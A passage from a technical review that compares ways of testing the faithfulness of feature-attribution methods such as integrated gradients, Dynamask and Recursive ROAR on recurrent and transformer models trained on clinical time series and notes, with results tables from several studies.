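In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) tested several attribution methods on a GRU with 200 hidden units, trained to predict death from 48 hours of 31 features using about 23,000 MIMIC-III admissions. They replaced each patient's highest-ranked inputs with the feature's average over that patient's stay. Replacing the inputs ranked highest by their own method, Dynamask, changed the predictions more than replacing those ranked highest by any other method tested. The other methods included integrated gradients (IG), LIME and DeepLIFT, but not plain gradients. Even so, few predictions switched between survival and death.

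The comparison favours Dynamask because Dynamask, unlike IG, was optimised for almost the same quantity that the test measures. For each patient, Dynamask searches for the 10% of inputs that change the prediction most when replaced by a moving average. In this experiment, the averaging window extended 48 hours in each direction, so it covered the whole stay.

Replacing values with a patient's own average also misses the importance of inputs that stay constant, because it only tests the effect of changes during the stay. Age and sex do not change, so replacing them with their average has no effect. If the GRU relied heavily on age, a faithful method would rank age high and score worse on this test as a result. The same is true of a lactate that stays abnormally high at 8 mmol/L for two days.

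### Training a network to expect gaps

While training each network, Turbé and colleagues replaced random stretches of the data with noise, covering up to 80% of a series. This let them later replace the highest-ranked points with the same kind of noise without retraining the network or giving it unfamiliar records. They measured the relative fall in the network's score for the predicted class, so a drop from 0.8 to 0.6 counts as 0.25, and calculated the area under the curve of this fall as they replaced more points.

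They tested six attribution methods on three datasets: synthetic waves, a public sensor dataset called FordA, and electrocardiograms (ECGs). The table gives the results for a bidirectional LSTM and omits one variant of DeepLIFT. Higher values are better.

| Method | Synthetic | FordA | ECG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.554 | 0.380 | 0.348 |
| IG | 0.480 | 0.364 | 0.326 |
| GradientSHAP (IG with random baselines) | 0.392 | 0.283 | 0.262 |
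| DeepLIFT | 0.381 | 0.248 | 0.165 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.291 | 0.207 | 0.099 |
| Random order | 0.302 | 0.181 | 0.088 |

IG came second on all three datasets, far ahead of random order and close to Shapley value sampling, which takes much more computation. On a convolutional network trained on the same ECGs, IG came only fourth of the six, so its good result may depend on the architecture. KernelSHAP did slightly worse than random order on the synthetic data. The study did not test plain gradients.

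The sizes of the attributions were less reliable than their order. Turbé and colleagues compared each method's scores with the actual changes in the prediction and found that no method's scores matched them well. An input with a score of 0.1 mattered more than one with a score of 0.05, but it did not necessarily account for 10% of the prediction.

A hospital can't apply this test to an LSTM already in use, because the test requires a network trained with random gaps. Such training may also teach a network to spread its reliance over more inputs. The training and test records also don't match exactly, since gaps chosen by importance may fall in different places from random ones.

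### Retraining on clinical notes

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, adapted ROAR to text and tried to solve its problem with redundancy. They studied two models, a bidirectional LSTM with an attention layer and the transformer RoBERTa, on eight datasets. Two of the datasets, Diabetes and Anemia, come from MIMIC-III, and their texts average over 2,200 words. The LSTM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 81% on Diabetes and 88% on Anemia.

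A note about a diabetic patient may contain both "insulin" and "metformin". If the network relies on "insulin", a faithful method ranks that word first, but a new network trained without it can use "metformin" and be just as accurate. The ordinary ROAR result then doesn't show whether the ranking was wrong or the information was redundant. In Recursive ROAR, the analyst masks the top 10% of words, retrains, ranks the remaining words with the new network, masks the next 10%, and so on. The new network should rank "metformin" near the top, so the next round masks it.

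The change affected the result on Diabetes, where gradients were found to be faithful only with the recursive test. The two tests were also compared on an artificial problem with 16 inputs, four of which carried the same information. With the weights of a linear model as the ranking, Recursive ROAR matched the ideal order of removal, while ordinary ROAR did worse.

No method was consistently the most faithful across the eight datasets, and the results depended on both the network and the task. IG took about 50 times as much computation as plain gradients and was rarely worth it.

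The Diabetes result is some of the best evidence for plain gradients in a recurrent clinical model, but it applies to words, not hourly measurements. After the first round, each ranking comes from a newly trained network, so the test measures how well gradients find useful words across a series of networks and supports the method more than any particular ranking. To check one published ranking from one LSTM, a hospital would still need to mask or permute that LSTM's inputs.

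Many clinical networks have attention layers, whose weights can rank features without gradients. Madsen and colleagues report that Jain and Wallace (2019) found little correlation between attention weights and gradients in the same kind of bidirectional LSTM, on the same datasets. Jain and Wallace took this as evidence that attention is unfaithful, but acknowledged that gradients might be unfaithful too. Madsen and colleagues argue that a correlation, whether high or low, does not show whether a method is faithful.

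The two methods also score different things. The attention layer weights the LSTM's hidden states, and the hidden state at one word contains information from the words around it. If "no" is next to "diabetes", the attention weight at "diabetes" may reflect both words, while gradients score each word separately. Some disagreement is therefore expected even if both methods are correct.

Jain and Wallace also changed a network's attention weights directly and found very different weights that gave the same prediction. Critics objected that real inputs might never produce such weights. Masked records have the same problem, since they may not resemble any real record.

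### Retraining on half of each record

In *GARLIC*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used retraining to compare their network with older interpretable ones. GARLIC combines a GRU with attention and a learned graph of relationships between variables. IMV-LSTM, one of the older networks, keeps a separate LSTM memory for each variable and also uses attention. The researchers ranked the inputs by each network's own importance scores, which do not use gradients, and retrained the network on the top, bottom or a random half of the inputs. The networks predicted death in the P12 dataset and sepsis onset in P19. The table gives the average AUROC of five training runs.

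| Inputs kept | IMV-LSTM, P12 | GARLIC, P12 | IMV-LSTM, P19 | GARLIC, P19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.840 | 0.864 | 0.848 | 0.910 |
| Top half | 0.762 | 0.856 | 0.821 | 0.880 |
| Random half | 0.752 | 0.747 | 0.763 | 0.847 |
| Bottom half | 0.701 | 0.711 | 0.796 | 0.825 |

GARLIC's top half kept almost all of its accuracy on P12. On the same dataset, IMV-LSTM's top half was only 0.010 better than a random half, and the random runs had a standard deviation of 0.052, so its scores showed no clear advantage over random selection. On P19, IMV-LSTM's bottom half did better than a random half. The bottom half also beat a random half on both datasets for RETAIN, another recurrent network with attention.

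One possible reason is that random removal leaves gaps in every series, whereas a ranking may remove some variables almost entirely and leave others intact. A recurrent network may perform better with a few complete series than with many that have gaps. In that case, a ranking could beat a random half without identifying the most important inputs.

The pattern of gaps can also leak information. The cells that remain depend on the original network's scores, which depend on the patient's readings. GARLIC receives a mask that marks missing values, so a retrained version might learn from the gaps which patients the original predicted to be high-risk. Retraining on the masks alone would show how much of the accuracy comes from the gaps.

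The study's statistical tests are also less strict than they may seem. Wang and colleagues tested for a steady decline in performance from all inputs to the top half, then the random half, then the bottom half. IMV-LSTM passed on P19 (*p* = 0.003) even though it performed better with the bottom half than with the random half, so passing doesn't prove that the order is right. They also allowed a difference of up to 0.10 when testing for equivalence, so they counted GARLIC's top half on P19 as equivalent to the full data even though the precision–recall score fell from 0.553 to 0.482.

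### Integrated gradients against newer methods

Yeo and colleagues compared faithfulness scores with clinical plausibility. They obtained the scores by masking inputs to five networks, none of them an LSTM or GRU. They replaced the highest-ranked measurements with the nearest other value of the same variable in the same patient, to keep the records realistic. The table gives the average effect on the predictions across three tasks and two MIMIC databases. TI-SAE is the team's own pattern-based method. BAT and STraTS are transformers, and HyMaTE combines a transformer with Mamba.

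| Method | Discrete transformer | Same, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| IG | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

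IG beat Dynamask and TimeSHAP, a version of SHAP for sequences, on all five networks. TI-SAE beat IG on four of them but did much worse on STraTS. The researchers attribute this to how STraTS mixes information from different variables.

TI-SAE has an advantage similar to Dynamask's in 2021, because part of its training rewards choosing patterns that preserve the prediction when kept and change it when dropped. TI-SAE does this with the network's internal states rather than the records, so the overlap with the test is less direct. Yeo and colleagues also helped IG by trying two baselines and keeping the one that scored better on faithfulness.

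Dynamask ranked first in 2021 and well behind IG in 2026, but the earlier result may still be right. Yeo and colleagues had to adapt Dynamask to networks that read irregular lists of events, and they replaced values differently. Their replacement method has its own weakness. If a patient's lactate stays high throughout, the method might replace a value of 8.0 with 7.8, which barely changes the prediction even if lactate is the main reason for it.

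### Agreement and conflict with the other tests

Temporal saliency rescaling improved on IG in all five of these networks, which is consistent with its gains in the tests with planted signals. Turbé and colleagues' good results for IG on a bidirectional LSTM agree with the high precision that Jang and colleagues found on a GRU, but conflict with Ismail and colleagues' 2020 benchmark. In that benchmark, removing input cells in order of saliency lowered the accuracy of LSTMs no faster than removing them at random.

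Different measures may explain part of this conflict. In some of Ismail and colleagues' datasets, hundreds of planted cells carried the same information, so a network could lose many of them and still choose the right class. Turbé and colleagues measured the network's score, which can fall long before its answer changes. Also, only Turbé and colleagues trained their networks with random gaps.

IG can score well on masking tests because of the same property that makes it score badly on the randomisation tests. In the invented linear model used to explain the randomisation tests, creatinine has a slightly larger weight than lactate, but the patient's lactate is much further from average. The gradient therefore ranks creatinine first, but setting creatinine to its average changes the score by only 0.24, while doing the same to lactate changes it by 2.00, which is the attribution IG gives lactate.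 The plain gradient does poorly on the masking test even though it correctly describes the model's sensitivity.

IG would also pass the masking test on the random-weight version of that model, because lactate again has the largest attribution and setting it to average again changes the score most. Yet IG fails a randomisation test that ignores signs, because it ranks the readings in the same order in both versions. On photographs, guided backpropagation similarly did well in a blurring test but failed the randomisation test.

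Permutation importance is less prone to this problem because it depends on the outcome. In a random linear model, a feature's weight is as likely to have the wrong sign as the right one, so permuting the feature is as likely to improve the predictions as to worsen them. The feature's average importance over many random models should therefore be close to zero. A gradient-based cohort ranking that agreed with permutation importance in a trained LSTM, but not in untrained ones, would be better supported than one that had passed only a masking test.
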